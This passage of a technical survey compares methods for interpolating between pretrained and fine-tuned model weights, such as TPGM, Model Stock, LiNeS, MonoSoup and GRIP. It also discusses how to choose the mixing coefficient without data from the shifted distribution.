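| Both | 82.9 / 56.6 | 81.6 / 64.9 |

BANG with both techniques gained 1.9 points over WiSE-FT under shift. Some of this may come from a better fine-tuned model, since Mixup raised that model's own accuracy under shift by 3.0 points. To isolate the effect of confidence, Lin and colleagues reduced the ordinary fine-tuned model's share of the weights, which raised the averaged model's accuracy under shift from 63.0% to 64.1%. But this is WiSE-FT with a smaller α, and they chose α separately for each shifted test set. The result suggests that the fine-tuned model had too much influence at α = 0.5, but not that overconfidence was the reason.

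### Shrinking the noise in fine-tuning

A smaller α could also help because it reduces noise. Suppose the ideal change to the weights is s, but fine-tuning makes the change τ = s + n, where n is noise from the particular training examples and their order. If n is perpendicular to s and the loss is the squared distance from the ideal weights, the loss at θ0 + ατ is

(1 − α)²|s|² + α²|n|²

With |s|² = 3 and |n|² = 1, the loss is 3 at the pretrained model, 1 at the fine-tuned model and 0.75 at α = 0.75. The best α is |s|²/(|s|² + |n|²), and the model there has a lower loss than both endpoints as long as neither s nor n is zero. If a distribution shift makes part of the useful change stop helping, that part counts as noise and the best α falls.

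This matches the finding that the best α was lower on the shifted sets than on ImageNet. It also matches the WiSE-FT result that small values of α worked best when there were few training images. However, both results would also follow if the best mix favoured the more accurate model.

If interpolation helps by reducing noise, it should help less when the noise has already been removed. Averaging several fine-tuned runs into a soup removes noise that differs between them, yet interpolating between a soup and θ0 still raised shifted accuracy. Noise that varies from run to run is therefore not the whole explanation, though noise from a shared training set would remain in the soup. The smallest components of τ, which might look like noise, also seem to matter for robustness, based on experiments in which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues removed them.

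The closest theory concerns the training path. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies whether fine-tuning a simple network recovers the missing useful features before it fits noise. If fine-tuning CLIP worked this way, early stopping should do about as well as interpolation, but early stopping did worse in the WiSE-FT experiments.

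### The centre of a basin

Neyshabur and colleagues conjectured that interpolation can bring a model closer to the centre of its basin. For example, the loss might be low whenever a single weight is between −1 and 1, with one model at −0.9 and another at 0.9. If a distribution shift moves this region by 0.3 in either direction, one of the models falls outside it. The midpoint, 0, stays inside unless the region moves by more than 1.

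This picture fits two models fine-tuned on the same task better than WiSE-FT. Zero-shot CLIP is about ten points less accurate on ImageNet than the fine-tuned model, so the two are not on opposite edges of a region of equally good models. Wortsman and colleagues point out that they interpolate between models trained on different data, unlike Neyshabur and colleagues.

Researchers often test this idea by measuring sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. A well-known objection is that sharpness can change even when the network computes the same function. For example, the toy network outputs x with both weights (1, 1) and weights (10, 0.1), but adding 0.1 to the second weight changes the output to 1.1x in the first case and 2x in the second. Adaptive sharpness avoids this problem by changing each weight in proportion to its size. Raising the second weight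 by 10% gives 1.1x in both cases.

Rescaling also affects interpolation. The midpoint of those two equivalent networks is (5.5, 0.55), which outputs 3.025x, so a basin's centre also depends on the scale of the weights. This probably matters less in fine-tuning, where both models inherit the scale of θ0.

Even after correcting for scale, studies did not find that flatter models were consistently more robust. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), whose tests included 71 versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, reports that sharpness does not consistently track performance on new data. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) measured adaptive sharpness along the lines from zero-shot CLIP to nine fine-tuned versions, using ImageNet-A as the shifted data, and found that flatter models consistently did worse. This is evidence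 against using flatness to predict robustness, though a model could still be near the centre of a sharp basin.

On some of the nine lines, no interpolated model beat zero-shot CLIP. Abdollahpoorrostam found that the fine-tuned models on these lines had at least one layer with almost no sharpness. Zeroing a random half of such a layer's weights before interpolating prevented the collapse in accuracy. The evidence for individual layers is limited to only four models and one shifted set. Layers with almost no sharpness also appeared on the successful lines, at the point where accuracy began to fall. Low sharpness might be a symptom of failure, because changing the weights of a model that already does badly may not raise its loss much.

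### BUMP and random directions

Moving a trained network's weights slightly towards another network's might help merely because it disturbs them. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 with 50 pairs of networks trained from different random initial weights. They rearranged the hidden units of one network in each pair to match the other's, then interpolated between the two networks. Accuracy rose slightly near each endpoint and fell towards the middle, a pattern they call a Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak.

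The table gives the average change in accuracy for networks 16 times the usual width, after moving their weights 10% of the way in each direction. The direction in the last row comes from flipping the sign of the difference between the two networks for a random half of the weights, which leaves the size of every change the same.

| Direction | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---:|
| Second network, units matched | +0.181 |
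| Second network, units not matched | −0.073 |
| Random point at the same distance | −0.002 |
| Second network, half the differences reversed | −0.077 |

Adding random noise to the first network's logits did not produce the gain either. The direction therefore matters, so the gain does not come simply from disturbing the network, though it could still come from moving towards the centre of a basin. With so many weights, a random direction and a direction with half the differences reversed are both almost perpendicular to the direction of the centre, so neither moves the network much closer to it. The fall in accuracy towards the middle is harder to reconcile with a single basin centred between the two networks.

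Kiss and colleagues also tested whether the corrections came from the second network. For each pair of networks, the interpolated model corrected about 60 of the first network's errors on 10,000 test images. On average, the second network was right on 40.7 of the corrected images and an unrelated network on 39.3. If the interpolated model were copying the second network's answers, we would expect a larger difference. When the interpolated model changed the first network's answer, it nearly always switched to the first network's second choice.

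The gain grew to about 1.5 points when they deleted 95% of each network's weights, which cut accuracy from about 94.5% to 74.6%. This fits the idea that averaging cancels noise, since the damaged networks had more errors to cancel. But these networks had no shared pretraining, the test data came from the reference distribution, and the main effect was far smaller than WiSE-FT's gains under shift.

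The result for random directions may not hold for large pretrained models. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that many random changes to the weights of such models improve them on particular tasks, but that this is rare in small models. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested 300 random changes on each of 18 models and kept the 20 that did best on a selection of maths problems, but on average only 20% of those kept also helped on other problems from the same set. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that random changes to the logits alone can produce the same gains, though it does not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights.

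### Experiments that could separate the explanations

One could test the effect of weight position alone by training a second model from θ0, with a different random seed, to reproduce the fine-tuned model's logits. If the two models' outputs also agreed on the test images, they would make the same errors, and averaging their outputs would cancel none of them. A gain from averaging their weights would then support the basin explanation.

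Extending Lin and colleagues' coloured patches to photographs could separate the effects of features and noise. A researcher could fine-tune two copies of CLIP, giving them either the same misleading patches or different ones, and separately vary the number of training images. If averaging works by diversifying features, different patches should give a larger gain, even with a lot of data. If it works by reducing noise, the gain should shrink as the data grows, whichever patches the copies have.

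Kiss and colleagues' comparison with an unrelated network would also be informative for WiSE-FT. One could take the images that the interpolated model corrects and count how many zero-shot CLIP gets right, then repeat the count with another zero-shot model of equal accuracy. If the gain comes from the two endpoints making different errors, the CLIP model used in the interpolation should get clearly more of these images right than the other model does.

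## Different mixes for different layers and averages of few models, from 2022

In the noise model of the previous section, the best α is |s|²/(|s|² + |n|²), where s is the useful part of the change to the weights and n is the noise. This ratio can differ between layers. If |s|² and |n|² are 9 and 1 in one layer, and 1 and 3 in another, the best coefficients are 0.9 and 0.25, and the total loss is 1.65. With one α for both layers, the best value is 0.71 and the total loss is 2.86.

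Separate coefficients help only if a developer can find good values. Researchers have chosen these values using labelled data, the geometry of the weights, or fixed rules.

### Learned soups and TPGM

Wortsman and colleagues fitted coefficients to their 72 CLIP ViT-B/32 models. Their learned soup gives model i a share α_i of the average and chooses the shares that minimise the loss on held-out images:

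Σ_j ℓ(β · f(x_j, Σ_i α_iθ_i), y_j)

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, y_j is the correct class of image x_j, and β rescales the logits. A softmax keeps the shares positive and makes them add up to 1. A second version learns separate shares for each layer. Both versions use the same 2% of ImageNet's training images as the greedy soup, or about 26,000.

| Soup | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifts (%) |
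|---|---:|---:|
| Greedy | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Learned, one share per model | 80.89 | 51.07 |
| Learned, separate shares for each layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |

Learning separate mixing shares for each layer raised accuracy by 0.48 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 0.20 under distribution shift, perhaps because the shares were fitted to ImageNet. Learned soups also need all 72 models in memory at once.

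Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, learn how far each layer of a single model may move. Their method, TPGM, gives each layer a radius γ. If fine-tuning moved the layer further than γ from its pretrained weights, TPGM pulls it back along a straight line to that distance. This is interpolation with

α = min(1, γ/|τ|)

where τ is the layer's part of the task vector. With |τ| = 5 and γ = 2, for example, α is 0.4. Weights, biases and embeddings count separately, so a ViT-B model has 154 radii. Trying just two values for each would take more than 10^45 combinations, so TPGM adjusts the radii by gradient descent while keeping the fine-tuned weights fixed. It does this on validation images from the reference distribution, because the training images would favour the fine-tuned weights that already fit them.

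For a CLIP ViT-B model fine-tuned on ImageNet, one round of 200 such steps after training was enough. The table compares the result with that of a single α, which Tian and colleagues varied from 0.1 to 0.9. The shifted sets are ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch, and the models chose among all 1,000 classes on each.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Average of three shifts (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned | 84.20 | 40.63 |
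| Single α | 82.11 | 50.68 |
| TPGM, with a penalty on large radii | 82.41 | 51.39 |
| TPGM | 84.19 | 48.62 |

TPGM kept the fine-tuned model's ImageNet accuracy and gained 8 points under distribution shift. Adding the penalty brings its ImageNet accuracy closer to the single-α model's, which makes the two fairer to compare. With the penalty, TPGM beats the single-α model by 0.3 points on ImageNet and 0.7 under shift.

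The learned radii were smaller in layers near the input. Tian and colleagues explain this with a bound on the error of a linear model:

(1 − α)εu + (ε + αD)v

Here ε is the distance from the pretrained weights to the ideal ones, and D is how far fine-tuning moved them. The typical input has a part of size u in directions that the training examples cover and a part of size v in other directions. If early layers already compute generally useful features, their ε is small and the bound is lower near θ0. But the bound changes linearly with α, so unless it is flat, its minimum is at α = 0 or α = 1. It can therefore help identify which layers should move more, but it can't be used to choose an intermediate α.

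TPGM can also run during training. Straight interpolation fails for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, so Tian and colleagues applied the radii after every fine-tuning step on DomainNet photographs. Accuracy was 83.6% on photographs and averaged 39.7% across four other domains, compared with 80.9% and 34.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Model Stock

Model Stock, the rule that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used to merge pairs of models, needs no labels. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Within each layer, all 50 task vectors had almost the same length l, and every pair had almost the same cosine similarity c.

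The method follows from these two facts. Let m be the average of a layer's task vector over infinitely many seeds, so that each run's vector is τ_i = m + n_i.

1. The dot product of two different task vectors is cl². Averaging over many pairs gives |m|² = cl².
2. The dot product of τ_i with m is also cl², so n_i is perpendicular to m and |n_i|² = l² − cl² = (1 − c)l².
3. The deviations n_1 and n_2 are perpendicular to each other, so averaging two runs halves the squared noise, to (1 − c)l²/2.
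4. Putting these values into the noise formula gives the point closest to m on the line from θ0 to the average of the two runs:

λ = c/(c + (1 − c)/2) = 2c/(1 + c)

With two models, a cosine of 0.5 gives a coefficient of 0.67, and a cosine of 0.2 gives 0.33. With N models, the coefficient is Nc/(1 + (N − 1)c), which approaches 1 as N grows because averaging more runs leaves less noise. At c = 0.2, reaching 0.67 takes eight models. Biases and the last layer have higher cosines than the attention and other large weight matrices, so they stay closer to their fine-tuned values.

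The derivation assumes runs that differ only in their seed, so it does not cover runs with different learning rates, whose task vectors can differ in length. Many pairs in the pairwise alignment study differ in learning rate.

Jang and colleagues usually merge the two runs after every epoch and continue both from the merged model. The table compares this method with soups of CLIP ViT-B/32 models. The first group of Model Stock and fine-tuning runs used 10 epochs and minimal image augmentation, while the second used 16 epochs and stronger augmentation.

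| Method | Runs | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifts (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned, 10 epochs | 1 | 78.35 | 47.03 |
| Uniform soup | 48 | 79.76 | 52.08 |
| Greedy soup | 48 | 80.42 | 50.83 |
| Model Stock, 10 epochs | 2 | 79.89 | 50.99 |
| Fine-tuned, 16 epochs | 1 | 79.72 | 46.37 |
| Uniform soup | 71 | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 71 | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Model Stock, 16 epochs | 2 | 81.19 | 48.69 |

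With 10 epochs, Model Stock came within about half a point of the greedy soup on ImageNet and matched it under distribution shift, with a twenty-fourth of the training. With 16 epochs, it was slightly better than the greedy soup on ImageNet but 2 points worse under shift. On the larger ViT-L/14, it raised fine-tuned accuracy from 87.1% to 87.7% on ImageNet and from 68.0% to 73.5% under shift.

Jang and colleagues attribute these gains to being near the centre, m. This fits ImageNet, where averaging 50 seeds raised accuracy from 79.7% to 80.6%, but it can't fully explain the gains under shift. The 50-seed average, their estimate of the centre, scored 48.9% on the shifted sets. A merge of just two runs, done once after training, scored 50.4% despite being further from the centre. With four runs, the score fell to 49.8%, because the formula keeps less of θ0 as runs are added. Much of the gain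 under shift therefore seems to come from the pretrained weights. The formula gives the best estimate of the average effect of fine-tuning, which can include shortcuts that every run learns.

Using separate coefficients for each layer also accounts for only part of the gain. Jang and colleagues tried a single coefficient for the whole model, computed from the angle between the weights of its transformer blocks (the repeated groups of layers that make up most of the network). The resulting model scored 79.6% on ImageNet and 48.3% under distribution shift, compared with 80.1% and 48.8% with separate coefficients.

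### Scaling by depth

LiNeS applies a simple rule to one fine-tuned model. Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, increase the coefficient linearly with depth. In a network with L blocks, block number k gets

α_k = a + b(k − 1)/(L − 1)

With a = b = 0.5 and 12 blocks, for example, the coefficient is 0.5 for the first block, 0.73 for the sixth and 1 for the last. The idea is that early layers compute features useful for many tasks, such as edges and textures, while later layers adapt to the particular task.

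Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on each of eight image tasks and tested it on that task and the other seven. They set the last block's coefficient to 1 and chose the first block's separately for each model, to balance accuracy on the trained task against accuracy on the others. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the trained task from 48.3% to 90.5% and lowered it on the others from 48.3% to 38.0%. LiNeS brought the others back to 48.0% and kept 90.3% on the trained task. Reversing the rule, so that the last blocks had the smallest coefficients, did worse on both measures, so the order of the coefficients matters as well as their average.

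Heterogeneous model averaging, which Lin and colleagues proposed in their study of the alignment tax of RLHF, applies a similar idea to language models. It divides the layers into an input, a middle and an output part, each with its own α. For a given average of the three coefficients, it searches for the values that make the mixed model most likely to produce answers written by the RLHF model. A developer can choose the average to set how much of the old abilities to keep, and fitting α separately for each part helps preserve the reward.

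Keeping the earliest parts closest to θ0 is not always best, since RETAIN's best simulated robot policies kept the fine-tuned vision encoder unchanged.

### MonoSoup

A layer's update can also contain a mixture of useful changes and noise. MonoSoup, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose in the same paper as their pairwise study, therefore uses two coefficients within each layer. It needs only one fine-tuned model and no data. It treats the layer's update as a matrix W and applies the singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum:

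W = σ_1u_1v_1ᵀ + σ_2u_2v_2ᵀ + …

Each term, or direction, turns one input pattern v_i into one output pattern u_i. The singular value σ_i is its strength, and the terms run from strongest to weakest. The method has four steps:

1. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get p_i, and compute the effective rank, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i). If k directions are equally strong and the rest are zero, this equals k.
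2. Put that many of the strongest directions in W_strong and the rest in W_weak.
3. Compute ρ, the square of the strongest weak singular value divided by σ_1, and q = |W_weak|/|W|.
4. Replace W with (1 − λ)W_strong + λW_weak, where λ = ρ + (1 − ρ)q.

For singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 3.4. Treating the first three directions as strong gives ρ = 0.06, q = 0.21 and λ = 0.26. The edited layer keeps 74% of the strong part and 26% of the weak part.

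Both parts shrink, so MonoSoup also moves the model back towards θ0, as a single α does. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues derive λ from conditions on the weak part, such as keeping that part when the singular values are similar in size. Giving the strong part a weight of 1 − λ is a separate choice and can have odd results. If the singular values are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, and the first three directions count as strong, λ is about 0.9, so the method removes most of the update.

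On 20 smaller image tasks, keeping only the strongest 5% of the directions gave about the same accuracy as the full update. But for CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, deleting the weak directions lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, even when the remaining directions held 95% of the sum of squared singular values. ImageNet's 1,000 classes may need many small changes that a task with ten classes does not, so methods tested only on small tasks could discard directions that matter in larger ones.

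Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues applied MonoSoup to 70 of the CLIP models from the soup experiments. This raised accuracy under shift but slightly lowered ImageNet accuracy for a few models. The next table shows results for four of the 70, with ImageNet accuracy first in each cell, then average accuracy over five shifted sets. "Fixed split" replaces the effective rank with a rule that the strong part must hold 80% of the sum of squared singular values.

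| Fine-tuned model | Before (%) | Best single α (%) | LiNeS (%) | MonoSoup (%) | MonoSoup, fixed split (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best under shift | 78.11 / 50.67 | 78.12 / 51.54 | 78.25 / 51.56 | 78.21 / 50.91 | 78.29 / 51.60 |
| Worst under shift | 76.53 / 36.71 | 77.11 / 45.20 | 78.13 / 41.33 | 78.03 / 42.78 | 78.55 / 44.21 |
| Best on ImageNet | 80.38 / 47.96 | 78.73 / 49.12 | 80.46 / 49.10 | 80.34 / 48.94 | 80.03 / 49.95 |
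| Worst on ImageNet | 74.99 / 38.64 | 78.00 / 45.75 | 77.31 / 44.96 | 77.38 / 45.22 | 77.76 / 46.54 |

MonoSoup with the automatic split gained up to 6.6 points under shift but did worse there than the best single α for all four models. The researchers chose the single α only by its accuracy on the shifted sets, so the comparison favours it on those sets and puts it at a disadvantage on ImageNet. The fixed split did better than the single α under shift for three of the four models, but someone has to choose its 80% threshold.

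In language models, MonoSoup recovered some abilities that fine-tuning had damaged. Training Qwen3-0.6B on English maths problems lowered its average accuracy on maths in eight languages from 32.6% to 30.6%, and MonoSoup raised it to 33.8%. The edit takes about 3 seconds for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 83 seconds for a language model with 14 billion weights.

### Learning coefficients from a reward

*GRIP* (Wu and Lin, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to mix two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. Both descend from a common base, and neither is the pretrained version of the other. GRIP fits 74 coefficients: one for the attention part of each of the 36 layers, one for each layer's feed-forward part (which processes each token separately), and two for the remaining weights. Each coefficient is the reasoning model's share of the mix and starts at 0.8.

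At each step, the mixed model writes 16 answers to each of 32 maths problems. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.4, which is larger for answers that are long compared with other correct answers to the same problem. To update a coefficient, GRIP takes the dot product of the ordinary gradient for that part's weights and the difference between the two models' weights. Only 74 numbers change, but the model still has to write all the answers. Training took 750 steps and about 42 hours on eight H200 GPUs.

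| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reasoning | 76.0 | 10,856 |
| Direct | 58.3 | 3,153 |
| Single α = 0.8 | 75.7 | 9,189 |
| GRIP | 76.5 | 7,930 |

GRIP used 27% fewer tokens than the reasoning model. Its accuracy was slightly higher only because it solved two more problems in a set of 30 competition problems. On the other four benchmarks, its average accuracy was about a point lower than the reasoning model's.

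The single-α baseline is weak because So and colleagues fixed α at 0.8. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with a similar pair of models, a single α of 0.7 also saved 27% of the tokens, though on different problems. When So and colleagues varied α in a separate experiment, the best single value reached 76.0% accuracy. Keeping attention at 0.5 and setting only the feed-forward parts to 0.9 reached 78.2%, higher than GRIP. This suggests that two well-chosen coefficients may provide much of the benefit of using 74, although So and colleagues chose the 0.9 on the test benchmarks and GRIP also aims for short answers.

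GRIP's coefficients kept the early layers closest to the reasoning model and moved the middle and late layers further towards the direct model. This pattern also differs from the LiNeS one.

### Searching around the pretrained model

Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, use labelled images from a shifted set to search among mixes of θ0 and two fine-tuned models:

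1. Average the two fine-tuned models to make a third candidate.
2. Try moving each candidate towards θ0 or away from it by 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its distance from θ0. Keep moves that improve validation accuracy.
3. Add the average of the three resulting candidates, and repeat with moves of 1% to 4%.
4. Return the candidate with the best validation accuracy.

Every candidate is a mix of the same three sets of weights, so the search effectively chooses two coefficients. It requires only a few dozen accuracy measurements and no training.

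Buades and Lisani tested it on two CLIP ViT-B/32 models, using 20% of a shifted set for the search and the rest for testing. With ImageNet Sketch guiding the search, the resulting model scored 77.2% on ImageNet and averaged 51.9% on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch. Model Stock scored 79.7% and 48.9% with the same two models. Searches guided by ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R gave similar averages on the three shifted sets, so the gain carried over between sets, but the ImageNet-R search lowered ImageNet accuracy to 71.3%.

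The search did worse than Model Stock on both measures when guided by ImageNet images alone, at 79.5% and 47.5%. Its advantage under shift therefore came from the labels for the shifted data. A developer with such labels could also use them to choose one α between θ0 and the plain average of the two models, but Buades and Lisani do not report that baseline.

### Comparison with a well-chosen single α

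The methods differ in what they require beyond θ0:

| Method | Fine-tuned models | Labelled data for the coefficients | Coefficients |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Single α | 1 | None at α = 0.5, or a validation set | 1 |
| Layer-wise learned soup | 72 | About 26,000 reference images | One per model and layer |
| TPGM | 1 | Reference validation set | 154 for ViT-B |
| Model Stock | 2 | None | One per layer, computed from angles |
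| LiNeS | 1 | Trained and other tasks, or none with preset values | 1 or 2 |
| Heterogeneous model averaging | 1 | Answers from the model after RLHF | 3 |
| MonoSoup | 1 | None | Two per weight matrix, computed by formula |
| GRIP | 2, already released | 40,196 maths problems with answers | 74 |
| Barycentric search | 2 | Part of a shifted set | 2 in effect |

A developer can interpolate between θ0 and the result of any of these methods, so the fairest comparison is between whole curves of reference and shifted accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared LiNeS (with a = b = 0.5) to WiSE-FT this way, averaging over 70 CLIP models from the soup experiments, and LiNeS had better curves on all five shifted sets. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that MonoSoup's average curves were better still. TPGM also did better than a single α across the settings that Tian and colleagues tried.

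For CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, the average gains over a single α are fairly consistent but small. With the penalty on large radii, TPGM gained 0.7 points under shift. On two models that started from CLIP's caption vectors, MonoSoup gained 0.6 points over the best single α. The LiNeS and MonoSoup curves come from the same fine-tuned models and test sets, so they are not independent confirmations. A single α can also do better on individual models. On the model that did worst under shift, the best single α beat LiNeS by 3.9 points on the shifted sets.

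There is less evidence for language models. MonoSoup did better than LiNeS on Qwen3-0.6B in all 15 comparisons on maths and multiple-choice questions, but only by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not test a single tuned α there.

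## Choosing the mixing coefficient without data from the shifted distribution, from 2024

A well-chosen α is difficult to improve on, but choosing it requires data. The best value depends on the distribution shift, and developers usually release a model before knowing which shifts it will encounter. They can choose α using held-out data from the reference distribution, but this tends to give a value too close to the fine-tuned model. For the largest CLIP model that Wortsman and colleagues tested, ImageNet accuracy peaked with α between 0.6 and 0.7, whereas average accuracy on the five shifted datasets peaked at 0.35.

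*DaWin* (Oh et al., 2024) measured how much accuracy is lost by choosing α without data from the shifted distribution, using the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32. The α with the best accuracy on reference validation data averaged 51.0% accuracy on the shifted sets. Using each shifted set's labels to choose the best α for that set raised the average to 55.0%.

The table below gives invented accuracies for a model fine-tuned on photographs. The pretrained model is accurate on sketches but inaccurate on photographs from new cameras.

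| α | Reference (%) | Sketches (%) | New cameras (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 76 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 83 | 73 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 85.5 | 72 | 46 |
| 0.75 | 86 | 68 | 48 |
| 1 | 85 | 62 | 47 |

Choosing α by reference accuracy gives α = 0.75. That is also the best value for new cameras, but on sketches it gives accuracy 5 points below the best.

### The default of 0.5

Wortsman and colleagues' default, α = 0.5, needs no data. For CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, it averaged 76.9% on the shifted sets, compared with 77.4% for the best single α. The loss on individual sets ranged from zero on ImageNet-V2 to 1.1 points on ImageNet-A. For ViT-B/16, the average loss was also 0.5 points, and the loss on ImageNet-A was 2.4 points. In the invented example, the default loses 1 point on sketches and 2 points on new cameras.

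The default α does worse when fine-tuning has damaged a very strong pretrained model. It scored 6.3 points below the best α on the video frames of YTBB-Robust, and its value was also too high for BASIC-L.

### Choosing α on the test sets

Many published results use the α that did best on each test set. In the example, this would mean reporting 73% on sketches and 48% on new cameras, an average of 60.5%. No single model in the table averages more than 59%, so a user who doesn't know which shift to expect can't get the reported accuracy.

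Xue and Xu (2026), in *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2*, state that they chose α on their evaluation benchmarks. Their model finds pictures of clothes that match a written query. They tried ten values of α and kept 0.4, which gave the largest minimum lead over the baselines across three benchmarks. They argue that the risk of overfitting is minimal because both endpoints are fixed and α is a single number. They report that every value from 0.3 to 0.6 beat all the baselines.

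The argument is right about chance, because models at neighbouring values of α are similar and picking the luckiest of ten can't raise the score much. But test labels also help identify which α suits those benchmarks, and a developer facing a new shift doesn't have those labels. Choosing a single number per test set produced the 4-point gain in Oh and colleagues' experiment.

The advantage should be smaller for Xue and Xu, who used the same α on all three benchmarks. Even so, they lead on one of them, Fashion200k, by only 0.003 in recall at 10, the share of relevant products that appear among the first ten results. That lead also depends on new relevance labels from a language model. With the original labels, which they found to be biased, a rival model was 2.7 points ahead. They describe choosing α on the benchmarks as standard practice for WiSE-FT, but Wortsman and colleagues reported results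 at both α = 0.5 and the best α. Xue and Xu could have done the same, since 0.5 lies within their range.

Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, also chose α in hindsight, but present the result as an upper bound. They repeatedly fine-tuned a model on all the images a wildlife camera had taken so far, then tested it on the next period. Interpolation could recover some of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning. They describe choosing such settings without future data as an open challenge. The α that worked best in the latest period may not suit the next one, which, they point out, may resemble an earlier season more closely.

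### Tolerance rules

A developer with only reference data can decide in advance how much reference accuracy to give up:

1. Measure the fine-tuned model's accuracy on held-out reference data and set a tolerance, such as 1 point.
2. Measure the accuracy of interpolated models at a series of values of α.
3. Use the smallest α whose accuracy is within the tolerance.

This method takes one evaluation per value of α and no training. It assumes that moving towards the pretrained model helps under the shift as long as reference accuracy doesn't drop much.

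Wortsman and colleagues considered tolerances of 0, 0.1 and 1 point when they compared CLIP models of different sizes. They also published accuracies for 21 values of α, so the rules can be compared. For each rule, the table shows the average accuracy on the five shifted sets at the α selected from the ImageNet accuracies, with ties going to the smaller α.

| Model and weights fine-tuned | Best on ImageNet (%) | α = 0.5 (%) | Tolerance 0 (%) | Tolerance 1 point (%) | Best single α (%) |
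|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-L/14@336px, all | 76.0 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| ViT-L/14@336px, last layer | 74.8 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 75.7 | 75.9 |
| ViT-B/16, all | 61.4 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 63.5 |
| ViT-B/16, last layer | 58.3 | 61.0 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 61.1 |

A tolerance of 1 point does about as well as the default of α = 0.5, and both stay close to the best single α. Zero tolerance does poorly when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because ImageNet accuracy then keeps rising until α is close to 1. For BASIC-L, a tolerance rule would have beaten the default, because α = 0.2 matched the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and did better than α = 0.5 under distribution shift.

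Very small tolerances need a lot of validation data. With 2,000 images and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, although comparing two models on the same images is more precise.

In the invented example, a tolerance of 0 points selects α = 0.5 and a tolerance of 2 points selects α = 0.25. The larger tolerance gains 1 point on sketches but loses another 5 on new cameras. You can't tell from reference accuracy that the pretrained model is poor at one of the shifts.

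Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, chose α by checking the model's behaviour instead of its accuracy. They took language models that reason before answering and fine-tuned them on example answers without any reasoning, which often made the models stop reasoning. They then chose the largest α at which the model still began to reason on every input in a calibration set from the new task. This check needs only the first few tokens of each answer. Because the models reasoned less often as α rose, a binary search finds this α in at most eight steps. The procedure added about five minutes and $0.25 of computing to each fine-tuning run.

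The experiments covered four models on Rust programming and text summarising. On average, the interpolated models scored 5.6 points higher than the original models in Rust and 2.6 points higher in summarising. Their scores on unrelated tests, such as maths and science questions, changed by +0.6 and −1.9 points. Without interpolation, those scores fell by 3.9 and 12.7 points. The unrelated tests measure whether the models keep their old skills, so they don't show whether the new skill works under a distribution shift.

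However, a loss of reasoning is an imperfect warning sign. Olmo3 never stopped reasoning, so the rule set α = 1, and the model's scores on unrelated tests remained 3 points lower after training on summaries. For Qwen R1-D, the rule recovered 2.2 points on the unrelated tests but lost 8.5 points in Rust.

Feng and colleagues also varied the training settings for one model. Higher learning rates, more epochs and smaller batches generally led to a smaller α. Over seven runs, the rank correlation between α and a combined measure of training strength was −0.955. A default of 0.5 does not adjust for how strongly the model was fine-tuned.

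### Labelled data from another shift

Yadav and colleagues tuned α for their robot policies on one changed scene and tested on two others. On the real robot, they tried only 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The policy for wiping the whiteboard did as well in the test scenes as in the tuning scene, but the policy for the plates did better in the tuning scene. The gap was larger in simulation, but they attribute this to some changes being harder than others for the simulated policy, so it doesn't measure the effect of tuning alone. Results in the test scenes are still a fairer estimate of performance in a new place than those in the tuning scene. They leave finding a rule for choosing α without such tuning to future work.

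Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *AutoFT*, used labelled examples from another shift to choose how to fine-tune, rather than to choose α:

1. Collect up to 1,000 labelled examples from a shift other than those in the final test.
2. Pick a learning rate, a weight decay, a random seed and the weights of nine possible terms in the loss, including two penalties on distance from θ0.
3. Fine-tune briefly, for 10 to 100 steps, and measure performance on the shifted examples.
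4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 100 and 500 times, with a search algorithm that favours settings like those that did well.
5. Fine-tune fully with the best settings.
6. Interpolate with θ0, using the α with the best accuracy on reference validation data.

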